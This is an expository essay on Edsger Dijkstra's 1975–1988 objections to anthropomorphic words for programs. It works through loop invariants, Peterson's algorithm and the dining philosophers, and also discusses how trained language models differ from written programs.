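# Software engineering objections to anthropomorphic talk about programs

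## Programs, specifications and learned systems

Anthropomorphism is the description of something non-human in human terms. In computing, it mostly involves single words that people normally reserve for minds, such as "wants", "knows" and "believes". An engineer says that the server wants a password or that the compiler knows the type of a variable, and a chatbot's user complains that the model believes it is still last year. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1930–2002) thought this seemingly harmless shorthand did serious damage, and between 1975 and 1988 he argued that his profession should give it up.

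Dijkstra started work at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam in March 1952 as the first professional programmer in the Netherlands, according to the biography printed with one of his talks in *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989). In 1972 he won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and the citation praises his insistence that programs should be "composed correctly, not just debugged into correctness" (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Edsger Wybe Dijkstra*). Much of his writing circulated among colleagues as numbered, largely handwritten notes called EWDs, after his initials (CWI, *E W Dijkstra brilliant colourful and opinionated*).

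His case against mental words depends on a view of what it takes to be sure that a program is correct. A very small program can illustrate this view.

### A loop that adds up a list

Suppose that `a` is a list of `n` whole numbers, running from `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`, and that a programmer needs their sum. One line sets the starting values and a three-line loop does the adding:

```
total = 0; k = 0
while k != n:
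    total = total + a[k]
    k = k + 1
```

The sign `=` is an instruction to compute the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left. The sign `!=` means "is not equal to". Before each pass through the loop, the machine tests whether `k` differs from `n`. If it does, the machine carries out the two indented lines; otherwise, the loop ends.

These four lines are the program text, which stays the same however often the machine runs it. An execution is one run of the program, a sequence of states in time. A state consists of the value of every variable at one moment and the place the machine has reached in the text. In *A Case against the GO TO Statement* (1968), Dijkstra described the program as "spread out in text space" and the process as "spread out in time". The number of possible executions is unlimited, since every different list gives a different one.

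The place in the text has to be part of the state because a variable's value means little without it. In the same article, Dijkstra gave the example of counting people as they enter an empty room by adding 1 to a counter for each arrival. After someone walks in and before the 1 is added, the counter is one short. Similarly, after the first indented line and before the second, `total` already includes `a[k]`, but `k` still has its old value.

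A specification states exactly what a program must achieve, without saying how. The loop's specification could be that, for every list `a`, the program stops with `total` equal to the sum of the numbers in `a`. A program that added the numbers from last to first would also meet this specification. Without a specification, one can ask what the loop does, but hardly whether it is correct. In a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra called a program by itself "no more than half a conjecture". He saw the specification as the other half, and the programmer's task as turning the whole conjecture into a theorem.

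### The same fact, established twice

For the list 4, 7, 1, `n` is 3. One way to check whether the loop adds the list up correctly is to trace the run and record the values each time the machine reaches the test.

| Moment | `k` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 1 | 4 |
| After two passes | 2 | 11 |
| After three passes | 3 | 12 |

Now `k` equals `n`, so the loop ends, and `total` is 12, which is 4 + 7 + 1. Following what a program does step by step as it runs is called operational reasoning. Dijkstra defined it in his lecture *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985) as reasoning "in terms of the computational processes that could take place". The result is certain, but only for this list. The Williams College course notes *Reasoning About Code, Part 1* make the usual point that such checks are useful but can never amount to a proof, because the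 number of possible inputs is effectively infinite.

The other way uses an invariant, a statement about a program's variables that holds at a given point in every execution. The point chosen here is the test at the top of the loop, and the statement is that `total` equals the sum of the first `k` numbers in the list. All four rows of the table fit it. The reason for believing it, though, lies in the text, and it takes three checks, which follow the pattern in Williams College's *Reasoning About Code, Part 2*:

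1. The statement holds at the start. Both `k` and `total` are 0, and the sum of no numbers at all is 0 by convention.
2. Each pass preserves it. If `total` is the sum of the first `k` numbers, then adding `a[k]` makes it the sum of the first `k + 1` numbers. The next line raises `k` by 1, so `total` is once more the sum of the first `k` numbers, for the new `k`.
3. It gives the wanted result at the end. The loop ends only when `k` equals `n`, and the sum of the first `n` numbers is the sum of the whole list.

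The rules of proof behind these three checks (Hoare logic, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare) guarantee the result only if the loop stops, according to the notes from Williams College, so stopping needs a separate argument. The quantity `n - k` starts at `n` and falls by 1 with each pass, so it must reach 0, at which point the test fails and the loop stops.

This is axiomatic reasoning, which applies rules of proof to a program's text without following executions. The proof didn't require knowing the list's contents or length. It does assume that `+` on the machine is ordinary addition. If the machine stores numbers in a fixed number of digits, a large enough sum will overflow, and the specification would need a clause to rule that out.

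The difference between the two methods is easier to see in an incorrect program than in a correct one. If the programmer accidentally writes `k = 1` in the first line and tries the program on the list 0, 7, 1, it still returns the right answer, 8. A person who follows that run sees nothing wrong, because the number that the loop skips happens to be zero. But the first of the three checks fails immediately, because `total` should equal `a[0]` when `k` is 1, and the program sets it to 0 whatever the value of `a[0]`.

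### What training produces

A learned system's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers adjusted in training, and not from instructions that a programmer wrote. Language models, which power chatbots, are the kind that matters most here.

The smallest example has a single weight, `w`. The output is `w` times the input, and the training data is a single case in which input 2 should give output 6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say `w = 1`, which gives an output of 2 and an error of 4. The training rule multiplies the error by the input and adds a tenth of the result to `w`, which raises `w` to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 2.4, so the next round raises `w` to 2.28. After eleven rounds, `w` is within 0.01 of 3. People wrote the architecture (`w` times the input) and the training procedure (the rule for changing `w`), but the value 3 came from the data.

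Nobody can see in advance where training a neural network will end up, although this is easy with a single weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of nodes joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. When the output is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. In a network for images, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces, without a programmer coding either response. The first stage of training a leading language model takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further, either on selected data or with a score that favours outputs that people prefer or a checker can verify. They alternate this training with tests until the results show that the model meets "desired specifications". "Specifications"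 has a much looser meaning here than it did for the loop, because meeting them means getting satisfactory results on the cases that somebody tried. This is closer to running the loop on a few lists than to making a statement about every list.

The French developer Mistral (2026) reports that its model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. Only 52 billion are active for any piece of text, because the design uses only part of the network each time. The company lists 1.6 billion for the component that processes images. The model is open-weight, which means that anyone may download the weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 33,000 years, and would probably teach the reader very little about what the model does.

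A learned system still contains ordinary program text. An engineer could prove things about the software that multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products, just as with the summing loop. But such a proof covers only the arithmetic. Whether the output is a good answer to somebody's question depends on the weights, and developers find out what the weights do after training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

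Finding out what a trained model does mostly means testing it from outside. It can also mean interpretability, research that tries to establish what computations the network performs. The OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, then cut away parts until only the smallest piece that could still do a given task remained. One task was to finish quoted text in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. In the tiny piece that remained, an early part produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later part copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. This piece did the task without the rest of the network, and the model failed when the researchers deleted the piece's few connections.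 So for one trivial behaviour, people could write down roughly the procedure that training had produced. OpenAI adds that these models are far smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

### Three questions about a mental word

In its account of the quotation marks, OpenAI writes that the model can solve the task by "remembering" which kind of mark opened the text. People who object to such a mental word, or defend it, may be arguing about any of three things.

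People who object to saying that a program "remembers" may be asking whether the word is true of the machine. Whether a network remembers anything when it copies a value from an earlier position depends on what remembering is. Before agreeing that it does, a philosopher might ask whether the network has experiences or a past of its own.

Or they may be asking whether the word helps someone reason about the machine. "Remembering" could usefully lead a researcher to look for where the network holds the type of the mark. It could equally mislead the researcher into thinking that the network carries the type through all the text in between. In the circuit that OpenAI found, a late step fetches the type directly from the opening mark.

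Third, they may be thinking of how the word "remembering" affects readers. A reader who has never seen a circuit diagram may think the model looks back on its past, or may take the word for jargon. Because this is a question about readers, researchers can investigate it with a survey without first deciding what memory is.

Whether a mental word is true of a program, whether it is useful and whether it misleads people are separate questions. Sailors navigate by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth, which is false but works very well. A mental word might likewise help an engineer and still mislead the engineer's customers. Recent writers on language models keep these questions separate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts such terms as useful shorthand, provided that their scope is explicit and that the writer separates a comparison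 of function from any claim about underlying capacities. It leaves open whether the terms are true. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured how passages with and without mental words affected 815 readers, and they state that they take no position on whether it is philosophically appropriate to anthropomorphise AI.

Dijkstra touched on all three in his 1985 lecture. He dismissed the question of whether machines can think as no more relevant than whether submarines can swim, and he complained about what popular books had done to the public's idea of computers. His main argument was that mental words push programmers into operational reasoning and away from the program text, from which they could prove what they need to know. This argument does not depend on any view about which things have minds. Someone trying to prove the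 summing loop correct is not helped by thinking that the loop wants the sum, even if it somehow does.

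## What Dijkstra objected to, 1975 to 1988

Dijkstra attacked mental words in five texts, but only one is mainly about them. In the other four, he mentions them while discussing another subject. His objections vary from text to text. He makes at least six in all, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Five texts in thirteen years

Dijkstra began his campaign against anthropomorphic talk in *How do we tell truths that might hurt?* (1975), a list of opinions that he thought nearly all the computing scientists he knew well shared but didn't voice. Many of them are insults to a programming language or IBM. One, for which he gave no reason, is that using anthropomorphic terminology for computing systems is "a symptom of professional immaturity".

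In *On Webster, Users, Bugs and Aristotle* (1977), a set of remarks on how computing people talk, Dijkstra recalled that the heavy use of anthropomorphic terms in American computing literature shocked him when he began reading it regularly in the late 1950s. By 1977 he thought that these terms invite programmers to identify with a running program. He had also been reading *The Sleepwalkers*, Arthur Koestler's history of astronomy, and took from it that science had slowly given up Aristotle's animism, the habit of explaining things by souls or purposes inside them. He suggested that computing had not yet done so.

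*The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983) is about expensive computing projects that Dijkstra thought were obviously going to fail from the start. He blamed the habit of understanding new things by comparing them with familiar ones, which he thought fails for computers because nothing familiar is similar enough. He called anthropomorphism "the worst of all" such comparisons. Earlier in the text he had unintentionally used it himself by describing trees as "restless", and he left the word in and pointed out the slip.

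Dijkstra gave the lecture *On anthropomorphism in science* to an audience of philosophers at the University of Texas in September 1985. In his 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he said that teachers should never refer to parts of programs or pieces of equipment in anthropomorphic terms, nor let their students do so. He suggested that a department might fine undergraduates a quarter, graduate students two quarters and faculty members five dollars for breaking this rule. He predicted that one semester's fines would pay for two scholarships.

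In 1975 Dijkstra treated anthropomorphic language as a symptom of a problem, but he later came to treat it as a cause. In 1983 he wrote that such language "almost forces" a certain way of thinking on the programmer, and by 1988 he called the underlying analogy "paralyzing". Fining members of a department for using this language makes sense only if the language itself does some of the harm. If it merely reveals a habit of thought, they will choose their words more carefully and keep the habit. Dijkstra offered no evidence that the language does harm beyond what he had seen in his own profession.

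### The words he attacked

| Kind of word | His examples | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Mental verbs | programs that try, want, know, expect or believe | 1983, 1988 |
| Components as people | "When this guy wants to talk to that guy..." | 1985, 1988 |
| "Bug" | any mistake in a program, which he wanted to call an error | 1977, 1988 |
| "Intelligent" and "smart" | terminals, systems, components | 1977, 1983 |
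| "Language" | notations such as Pascal and Fortran | 1977, 1983 |

Dijkstra walked into a lecture hall at a conference, heard one sentence in which the speaker called two parts of a computer network "guys", and walked out. Some programmers went further than the speaker. In *IP*, a message to a programmers' mailing list, Pratt (2002) described a style of documentation in which software introduces itself in the first person and mentions what it likes doing. Pratt called the proposal to fine people for this sort of thing "strange".

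The list includes more than words about the mind. "Bug" describes a mistake as an animal, and "language" compares a notation with something people speak. Dijkstra treated all the terms as cases of one fault, but some of his complaints apply only to some rows of the table.

### Six complaints

Dijkstra's most general complaint is that mental explanations explain nothing. In 1985 he illustrated this with a mock history of physics. In his version, the ancient Greeks said that a stone fell because it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and that a heavier stone was heavier because it wanted this more. After Galileo discovered that heavier stones fall no faster, the explanation could be kept by adding that they were also lazier.

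The joke shows more than Dijkstra drew from it. Saying that the heavier stone is more eager suggests that it falls faster, which can be tested, and Galileo's result counts against it. The laziness was added afterwards only to cancel the eagerness, and with two adjustable desires one can explain the fall of any stone. So the complaint is sound against a desire that someone infers from behaviour and then uses to explain the same behaviour, as in "The loop stopped because it wanted to stop." It has less force against someone who commits to the desire beforehand and accepts being wrong.

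Dijkstra then argued that mental words also do harm. In his view, any analogy between a person and a thing is negligible compared with the differences, and speakers who describe a thing in human terms can't control which human connotations they bring in. His 1983 examples concern the word "language". A general announced that NATO was not interested in "artificially simplified programming languages such as PASCAL". Artificially simplifying English would leave people with less to say, but a simpler programming notation makes programs easier to reason about. Others concluded that a "living" programming language must be better than a "dead" one.

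"Intelligent" is a harder case for him. In 1977 he reported with delight that recent editions of *Webster's New Collegiate Dictionary* gave the word a third meaning, "able to perform some of the functions of a computer", with a computer terminal as the example. American colleagues checked their copies because they couldn't believe it. Dijkstra used the entry to tease artificial intelligence researchers, and at a symposium in Liège he wrote it on the blackboard in reply to one of them. But the entry also shows that a word can lose its connotations, since "intelligent" no longer implied a mind in this one use. A buyer of an intelligent terminal expected some computing power and presumably nothing else.

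At a meeting of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, Dijkstra had noticed how readily people anthropomorphize what they see. The members were watching a film of living amoebae taken through a microscope. For a long time they saw grey blots drifting about, which he compared to a sort of dynamic wallpaper and found rather boring. Then an amoeba in the middle of the screen began to divide. The two halves moved apart until only a thin thread connected them, and they seemed to pull at it more and more frantically. When the thread broke, a hundred scientists sighed with relief. Dijkstra said they had all felt how much the two halves "wanted" to get loose.

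Dijkstra told the story to show how pervasive anthropomorphism is, and it does that well, even though he was guessing at why the other ninety-nine sighed. It gives less support to a campaign against anthropomorphic words. In his account, the audience felt that the amoebae wanted something before anyone had described them that way. If people project desires onto blots unprompted by language, much of that projection may continue even if the words are banned.

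Dijkstra's main complaint, which he repeated in each of these texts after 1975, was that mental words lead programmers into operational reasoning. People exist in time, so a programmer who identifies with a program imagines living through its execution.

In 1988 Dijkstra objected to the word "bug" for a different reason, that it was dishonest. He said the metaphor suggests a creature that maliciously sneaks into the program while the programmer isn't looking, which disguises the fact that the programmer made the error. He also liked that saying "error" instead raises people's standards, because a program with only one bug passes for almost correct, while a program with an error is simply wrong. These arguments don't depend on whether programs have minds, but they do assume that a programmer wrote the mistake, which is doubtful for a learned system.

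In the 1985 lecture Dijkstra was more worried about the reverse habit of talking about people as machines than about whether machines can think. He had been reading articles on computer-assisted learning that, he thought, reduced education to building up conditional reflexes. In his view, they took Pavlov's dog to sum up mankind, although in his own experience it captured only a minute fraction of what is involved in being a dog. He called this habit a companion to talking about machines as people. He didn't name any of the articles or explain how one habit produces the other, so this is the least supported of his complaints.

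Dijkstra's remaining complaint, which reached far beyond computing, was that people get their idea of a cause from their own intended acts, such as tipping a bottle so that wine flows into a glass, and then see causes and effects in relations that have no direction. Newton's law says that force equals mass times acceleration, and there is no point in insisting that one side causes the other. A piezo-electric crystal changes shape under a voltage, and it also produces a voltage when deformed. In mathematics, he blamed the same habit for the popularity of "if A then B" where A and B are equivalent. People learn Pythagoras's theorem as a fact about right triangles, though any triangle whose sides satisfy the equation must also be a right triangle. He estimated that overlooking such symmetries often makes an argument two or four times as long, or worse.

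Dijkstra thought that anthropomorphic talk had hidden the symmetry between sending and receiving messages in computing. His 1971 paper *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* contains a good illustration. It deals with processes, which are programs that run side by side and sometimes have to wait for one another. Some systems offered two commands for this, "wait" and "cause". A process that executes "wait" stops until another process executes "cause". If the "cause" comes first, the signal is lost, and the process that then executes "wait" stops until the next "cause", which may never come. Dijkstra instead used a counter that can't go below zero. One process adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, waiting only if the counter is at 0. Whichever goes first, both processes can continue, and the counter returns to its starting value.

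So it can help to look for a description in which order doesn't matter. But a message that takes time to travel still arrives after it is sent, and a technician repairing a network needs to know which end to start from. The direction disappears only if the description already leaves out time. Dijkstra wanted programmers to leave it out, and his complaint about causes is about as persuasive as that larger proposal.

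### Von Neumann, Berkeley and Hopper

In 1977 Dijkstra wrote that computing got its anthropomorphic terminology from the mathematician John von Neumann, and that this was among the worst services von Neumann had done mankind. He repeated the charge in 1988. He gave no reference either time, but the obvious place to check is von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), the first widely circulated description of a computer that stores its own program.

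Von Neumann did write of "organs" and "neurons", give the machine a "memory" and compare it to the human brain. He took his logical notation from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had used it to describe networks of nerve cells. But the biological vocabulary had a use that Dijkstra might have been expected to like, because it let von Neumann state what each part of the machine had to do without deciding which electrical components would do it. A "neuron", for example, could be any component that switched in the right way.

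These terms are also names for parts of a body, whereas the words that troubled Dijkstra most were verbs. A machine can have organs without wanting or believing anything, and only "memory" comes close to the usage he complained about. It is also uncertain how much the *First Draft* influenced the way people spoke. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, it is the symbolic founding text of computer architecture, but early builders relied more directly on lectures and reports from the following year. The charge against von Neumann is therefore fair as far as the comparison with brains goes, but the *First Draft* doesn't show that he taught programmers to say that programs want things. Dijkstra softened the accusation in 1977, adding that the habit was probably more than a consequence of one man's taste.

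In the 1985 lecture, Dijkstra left out von Neumann and named two other offenders. The first was Edmund Berkeley, whose popular book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* came out in 1949 (Dijkstra placed it in the fifties). To show how preposterous he thought the title was, Dijkstra proposed two companion volumes, one on giant hearts that fall in love and one on giant souls that believe in God much faster than people can. A defender of Berkeley could have replied that the machines of 1949 did arithmetic, which people have to think to do, but did nothing that looked like falling in love.

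Berkeley was an insider who understood the field. Ptak (2014) describes him as a real mathematician, engineer and computer pioneer who was keen to make money from these interests and also ran the journal *Computers and Automation*. Grace Hopper, the second offender, wrote for the journal and programmed the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. This fits Dijkstra's claim that serious publications echoed the language of the popular press.

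However, Dijkstra mentioned only the title of Hopper's article. In *The Education of a Computer*, Hopper (1952) described one of the first compilers, programs that put together other programs. Suppose a mathematician needs the value of e^(-x²) · sin(cx). She lists the elementary steps: square x, take the exponential of minus the result, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the two results. For each step, the compiler looks up a ready-made piece of program in a library, adjusts it and fits it into place. The UNIVAC can then run the finished program. Hopper wrote that, with a good library, programming would take hours instead of weeks.

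The mental words in Hopper's article are fairly harmless in context. The UNIVAC's "standard knowledge" is the elementary arithmetic and logic that its engineers designed into it. The compiling routine must "remember" where it has placed each piece of program, which means keeping a record of positions. Hopper did describe the general aim as replacing the human brain "as far as possible" by an electronic digital computer, a description that would have annoyed Dijkstra. But a reader who took the title literally would learn within a few pages what the education consisted of.

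Hopper's diagrams also bear on Dijkstra's worry about treating people as machines. She drew the mathematician and the UNIVAC as the same kind of box, with an input, a control, a set of tools and an output. The mathematician's tools are memory, formulas, tables, pencil and paper. Her article thus combines a mechanistic picture of a person with human terms for a machine. But she took the box from the production line, where it stood for making cars and cans of tomatoes, so neither habit necessarily led to the other.

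### The dining philosophers

Dijkstra didn't keep to his own rules. Eight years after demanding that computing scientists call a bug an error, he told the philosophers in Texas that designs based on operational reasoning are "full of bugs". In 1988 he recommended teaching first-year students "a simple, clean, imperative programming language". These are slips of the kind he noticed with the restless trees, and they are less serious than the dining philosophers. He did warn that the reform would be harder than people thought.

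The dining philosophers problem is about processes that compete for equipment. The course page *Dining Philosophers* credits Dijkstra with creating it in 1965 and Tony Hoare with its present wording, so the philosophers may not have been Dijkstra's idea. In Dijkstra's 1971 version, five philosophers live in a house and do nothing but think and eat. Each needs two forks to eat his spaghetti and shares one with each neighbour, so two neighbours can never eat at once. If all five get hungry together and each picks up his left fork first, each holds one fork and waits for ever for the other.

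Dijkstra uses human words for more than the dining philosophers. In *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, processes go to sleep, are woken up and can be "eager" to perform an operation. Two neighbours can starve a philosopher to death by conspiring against him. Towards the end, Dijkstra introduces a "secretary" who serves several "directors" and may decide to keep one of them asleep or be "deaf" to his calls. In *A class of allocation strategies inducing bounded delays only*, he clearly identifies with a process, telling the starvation story in the first person. "My two neighbours can starve me to death", he writes, if the one on the left never leaves the table before the one on the right is eating, and the other way round.

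By his own account, such terminology had shocked Dijkstra since the late 1950s, so he was almost certainly aware of it when he wrote this, even though the campaign had not yet begun.

A better defence is that the argument does not depend on the anthropomorphic words. Dijkstra numbers each philosopher's state 0 for thinking, 1 for hungry and 2 for eating. No two neighbours may be in state 2 at once. A change from 2 to 0 can never break this rule, but a change from 0 to 2 can, so state 1 exists only to let a philosopher wait. He may go from 1 to 2 when neither neighbour is in state 2. This can become possible only when he has just entered state 1 or a neighbour has just gone from 2 to 0. The program therefore needs to make the test only at those moments, and Dijkstra could write the program almost mechanically. Every step still holds if one replaces "hungry" with "in state 1" throughout.

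He treats starvation in the same way. A strategy prevents it if nobody stays hungry for longer than some fixed, finite time. Dijkstra proves that, if every meal ends, a strategy achieves this exactly when it meets two conditions. Whenever somebody is asleep, somebody else must be eating or leaving the table, and there must be a limit to how often others are let in ahead of any hungry person. Since meals end, the first condition guarantees that people keep being admitted, and if one hungry person were never admitted, the others would eventually exceed the limit.

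From this he derives a general "permission" to admit people and a specific "obligation" to do so, for example when the last eater leaves while others are asleep. In 1985 he mocked a group of colleagues who had spent years on the "obligations" of an environment and the "responsibilities" of a component, and thought the terminology alone should have made them suspicious. His own terminology was just as suspicious, but it caused no trouble because he had stated exactly when the obligation applies and what it requires.

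The defence doesn't cover everything. Dijkstra found fault with the simple fork rule by imagining a run in which five hungry people each grab a fork, and with another rule by imagining himself between two greedy neighbours. In both cases, his reasoning relied partly on the human story. He could reply that one bad run is enough to refute a rule, and that he never used a story to show that a rule was right.

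That position is reasonable, but much milder than the one he took in 1988, under which he would have been fined five dollars for the dining philosophers. The milder position allows a mental word as an abbreviation for a definition, as long as proofs rely only on that definition. "Hungry" meets this condition. "This guy wants to talk to that guy" could meet it too if the speaker went on to explain which state of the network "wants" stood for, but Dijkstra left the room before he could have heard such an explanation.

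## Why he thought mental words spoil reasoning about code

Dijkstra never numbered the steps of his main argument, but a reader can assemble them from *The fruits of misunderstanding*, *On anthropomorphism in science* and *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*:

1. Mental words invite programmers to identify with a program as it runs.
2. People exist and act in time, so programmers who identify with a program think of it as a sequence of events.
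3. The claim that a program meets its specification is a claim about all its possible executions.
4. There are far too many executions to follow.
5. Someone who reasons from the program text can establish the claim without following any of them.
6. So programmers should stop using mental words.

Premises 1 and 2 are about programmers, and premises 3 to 5 are about programs. Dijkstra put nearly all his effort into the claims about programs, and his case for them is strong. But if he was wrong about programmers, saying that a program wants something would do no harm, even if all his claims about programs were true.

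### The board with two missing corners

In his 1988 talk, Dijkstra used a puzzle to show how wasteful it is to go through cases one at a time. The squares at two opposite corners of an 8 by 8 board are removed, leaving 62. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the rest of the board.

Checking that every possible placement fails would be extremely laborious. Dijkstra instead coloured the squares black and white, as on a chessboard. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour. If the two missing squares are white, the board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones, and no placement can cover it.

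This argument is also more general than the search. It works for every rectangle whose sides both have even length, and there are infinitely many of these, too many to check by trial. The condition is needed because on a 2 by 3 board, opposite corners have different colours, and two dominoes can cover the four remaining squares. Dijkstra concluded that one should deal with the members of a large set "by ignoring them and working with the set's definition". For a program, the set is all its possible executions, and the definition is the program text.

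Some colleagues who replied to Dijkstra in the debate Denning published in 1989 were unimpressed. Richard Hamming, known for his work on coding theory, called it fallacious to conclude from this puzzle that all programs would benefit in the same way. Jacques Cohen, who worked on programming languages, pointed out that for many interesting problems an exhaustive search is the only hope. His example was the four-colour conjecture, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians had proved it with a large search. Both objections are fair, because Dijkstra picked the puzzle for its very short proof, and it shows only that a claim about an enormous set can have one.

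Another difficulty is that the colours are not part of the definition of the board, so somebody had to think of them. One way to do that is by trying a few placements. Any placement of 30 dominoes leaves two squares of the same colour, and a person who fails several times on a real chessboard may well notice this. Noticing it can suggest the proof, even though the failed attempts prove nothing about other placements.

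### A story about a printer

Peterson's algorithm, which Gary Peterson published in 1981, lets two processes share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. Process 0 runs this program:

```
flag[0] = true
turn = 1
while flag[1] and turn == 1: wait
use the printer
flag[0] = false
```

Process 1 runs the same program with 0 and 1 exchanged. Both flags start as false, and `turn` can start as 0 or 1. The sign `==` means "is equal to". A process waits by repeating the test. After the last line, a process may do other work and later start again from the first line.

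Most people would explain the program with a story. Process 0 wants the printer, so it raises its flag to let process 1 know. It then politely gives way by offering the turn to process 1, and waits while process 1 wants the printer and has the turn. If process 1 isn't interested, process 0 goes straight in. If both want the printer at the same time, each offers the turn to the other, but `turn` can hold only one value, so the later offer replaces the earlier one. The process that made the earlier offer goes in, and the other waits for it to finish.

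Dijkstra would have objected to most of the verbs. Programmers often tell the same story in their variable names, calling a flag `interested`, for instance, as if the program wanted something. In Wilcox's version (2017), the variable that determines which process must wait is called `victim`.

The story is easy to remember and sounds convincing, but it sounds just as convincing for a program that doesn't work. Suppose a programmer swaps the first two lines, so that each process gives way first and raises its flag afterwards. Each process still announces its wish and gives way, and the later offer still replaces the earlier one. But both processes can now end up at the printer:

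| Step | `flag[0]` | `flag[1]` | `turn` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 0 sets `turn` to 1 | false | false | 1 |
| Process 1 sets `turn` to 0 | false | false | 0 |
| Process 1 raises its flag | false | true | 0 |
| Process 1 passes the test, because `flag[0]` is false | false | true | 0 |
| Process 0 raises its flag | true | true | 0 |
| Process 0 passes the test, because `turn` is 0 | true | true | 0 |

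If each process runs the test once, the two processes' steps, three each, can interleave in 20 orders. Only two of these put both processes at the printer: the order in the table and the same order with the processes swapped. A programmer who imagines a few plausible runs could easily miss both.

### A proof from the text

With the lines in Peterson's order, one can prove that the two processes never use the printer at the same time. A process is "inside" from the moment it passes the test until it lowers its flag, and "waiting" if it has set `turn` but hasn't yet passed the test. The proof needs two invariants, which hold between any two steps of any execution.

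The flag invariant is that a process's flag is true whenever the process is waiting or inside. This follows directly from the program text, because each process raises its flag before it sets `turn` and lowers it only when it leaves, and the other process never changes that flag.

The turn invariant is that if process 0 is inside while process 1 is waiting or inside, then `turn` is 0. The same holds with 0 and 1 swapped. If both processes were inside, `turn` would have to be 0 and 1 at once, so proving this invariant is enough to show that they are never inside together.

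At the start nobody is inside, so the turn invariant holds trivially. Because the two programs are mirror images, only the half about process 0 being inside needs checking. Three kinds of step might break it:

1. Process 0 passes the test. Either `flag[1]` was false or `turn` was 0. If `flag[1]` was false, the flag invariant rules out that process 1 is waiting or inside, so there is nothing to prove. If `turn` was 0, that is what the invariant requires.
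2. Process 1 starts waiting. It does so by setting `turn` to 0, which is again what the invariant requires.
3. Process 0 changes `turn`. It does this only before the test, when it isn't inside, so the invariant requires nothing.

No other step changes `turn`, moves process 0 inside or makes process 1 start waiting. This completes the proof.

The order of the first two lines matters because step 1 of the proof holds only if a process whose flag is down hasn't yet set `turn`. If the lines are swapped, the process may already have set `turn`, as happens in the table.

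A real machine reads `flag[1]` and `turn` one after the other, so the test is not a single step. The proof still holds, because either reading alone is enough to let the process in. Wilcox's version does separate the two readings, and it divides each process into six positions. He began the file with the comment "Look ma, no proofs!" and wrote it in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states the invariants and a tool tries to prove them automatically.

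### How quickly the orderings multiply

The summing loop has only one execution for a given list. Two processes that run side by side can have many executions from the same starting values, because nothing determines how fast each one runs. If each process has 10 steps, the 20 steps can be interleaved in 184,756 ways (20 choose 10).

| Steps per process | Orderings of two processes | Orderings of three processes |
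|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 90 |
| 5 | 252 | 756,756 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 5,550,996,791,340 |

If each process has 10 steps, adding a third multiplies the number of possible orderings by about 30 million, to roughly 5.55 trillion. Someone who already has a suitable invariant only has to check that each step preserves it, which means checking 30 steps instead of 20. The invariant will probably be harder to find with three processes, but the comparison still heavily favours Dijkstra's view.

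Systems programmers were slow to see why this mattered. Lampson (2023), in *Programming Concurrent Systems*, recalls that early operating systems kept two activities from interfering with each other by switching off interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop one task for another. "Willpower" was usually enough in that simple setting, and most system builders, including Lampson, saw no need for proofs. Machines with several processors, and personal computers with windows, had many more activities sharing the same variables. By the late 1970s, Dijkstra's work was seriously influencing most system builders.

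However, Dijkstra's premise that there are too many executions to follow needs some qualification, because operational reasoning can sort executions into groups instead of following them one at a time. An operational proof for the printer can group them by which process set `turn` last. Suppose that both processes are inside, and that process 0 was the last to set `turn`, which it set to 1. Process 1 had raised its flag before that and hasn't lowered it since. So whenever process 0 ran the test, `flag[1]` was true and `turn` was 1, which means process 0 can't have got in. The same argument applies to process 1 if it was the last to set `turn`.

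This proof covers every execution by dividing them into two groups. It is a careful version of the story, and its main idea is "whoever gave way last must wait". It would also have exposed the swapped lines, because process 1 might then have set `turn` before raising its flag.

In *Finding the correctness proof of a concurrent program*, Dijkstra conceded that an operational proof like this was "perfectly feasible" for the small program he was discussing. But he objected that for more complicated programs the groups themselves become too numerous, which leaves a "gnawing uncertainty whether nothing has been overlooked". Even the printer example can require a fair number of cases. The proof in the course notes *Peterson's Solution for 2-Process Mutual Exclusion* uses the values of the flags at successive moments, and its cases are subdivided far enough that one is numbered 1.2.1.

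Leslie Lamport, one of the main developers of methods for reasoning about concurrent programs, reached a similar view after using both kinds of proof. His article *A New Approach to Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* opens with the remark that it is "hopeless" to verify even a simple program of this kind by exhaustive testing, and it uses a form of operational reasoning. In later comments on the article, Lamport wrote that such reasoning gives very elegant proofs for tiny algorithms but "collapses under the weight of a complex problem". He recommended proofs by invariants for complex algorithms. This is better evidence than Dijkstra's word alone, since Lamport had reason to defend his own method.

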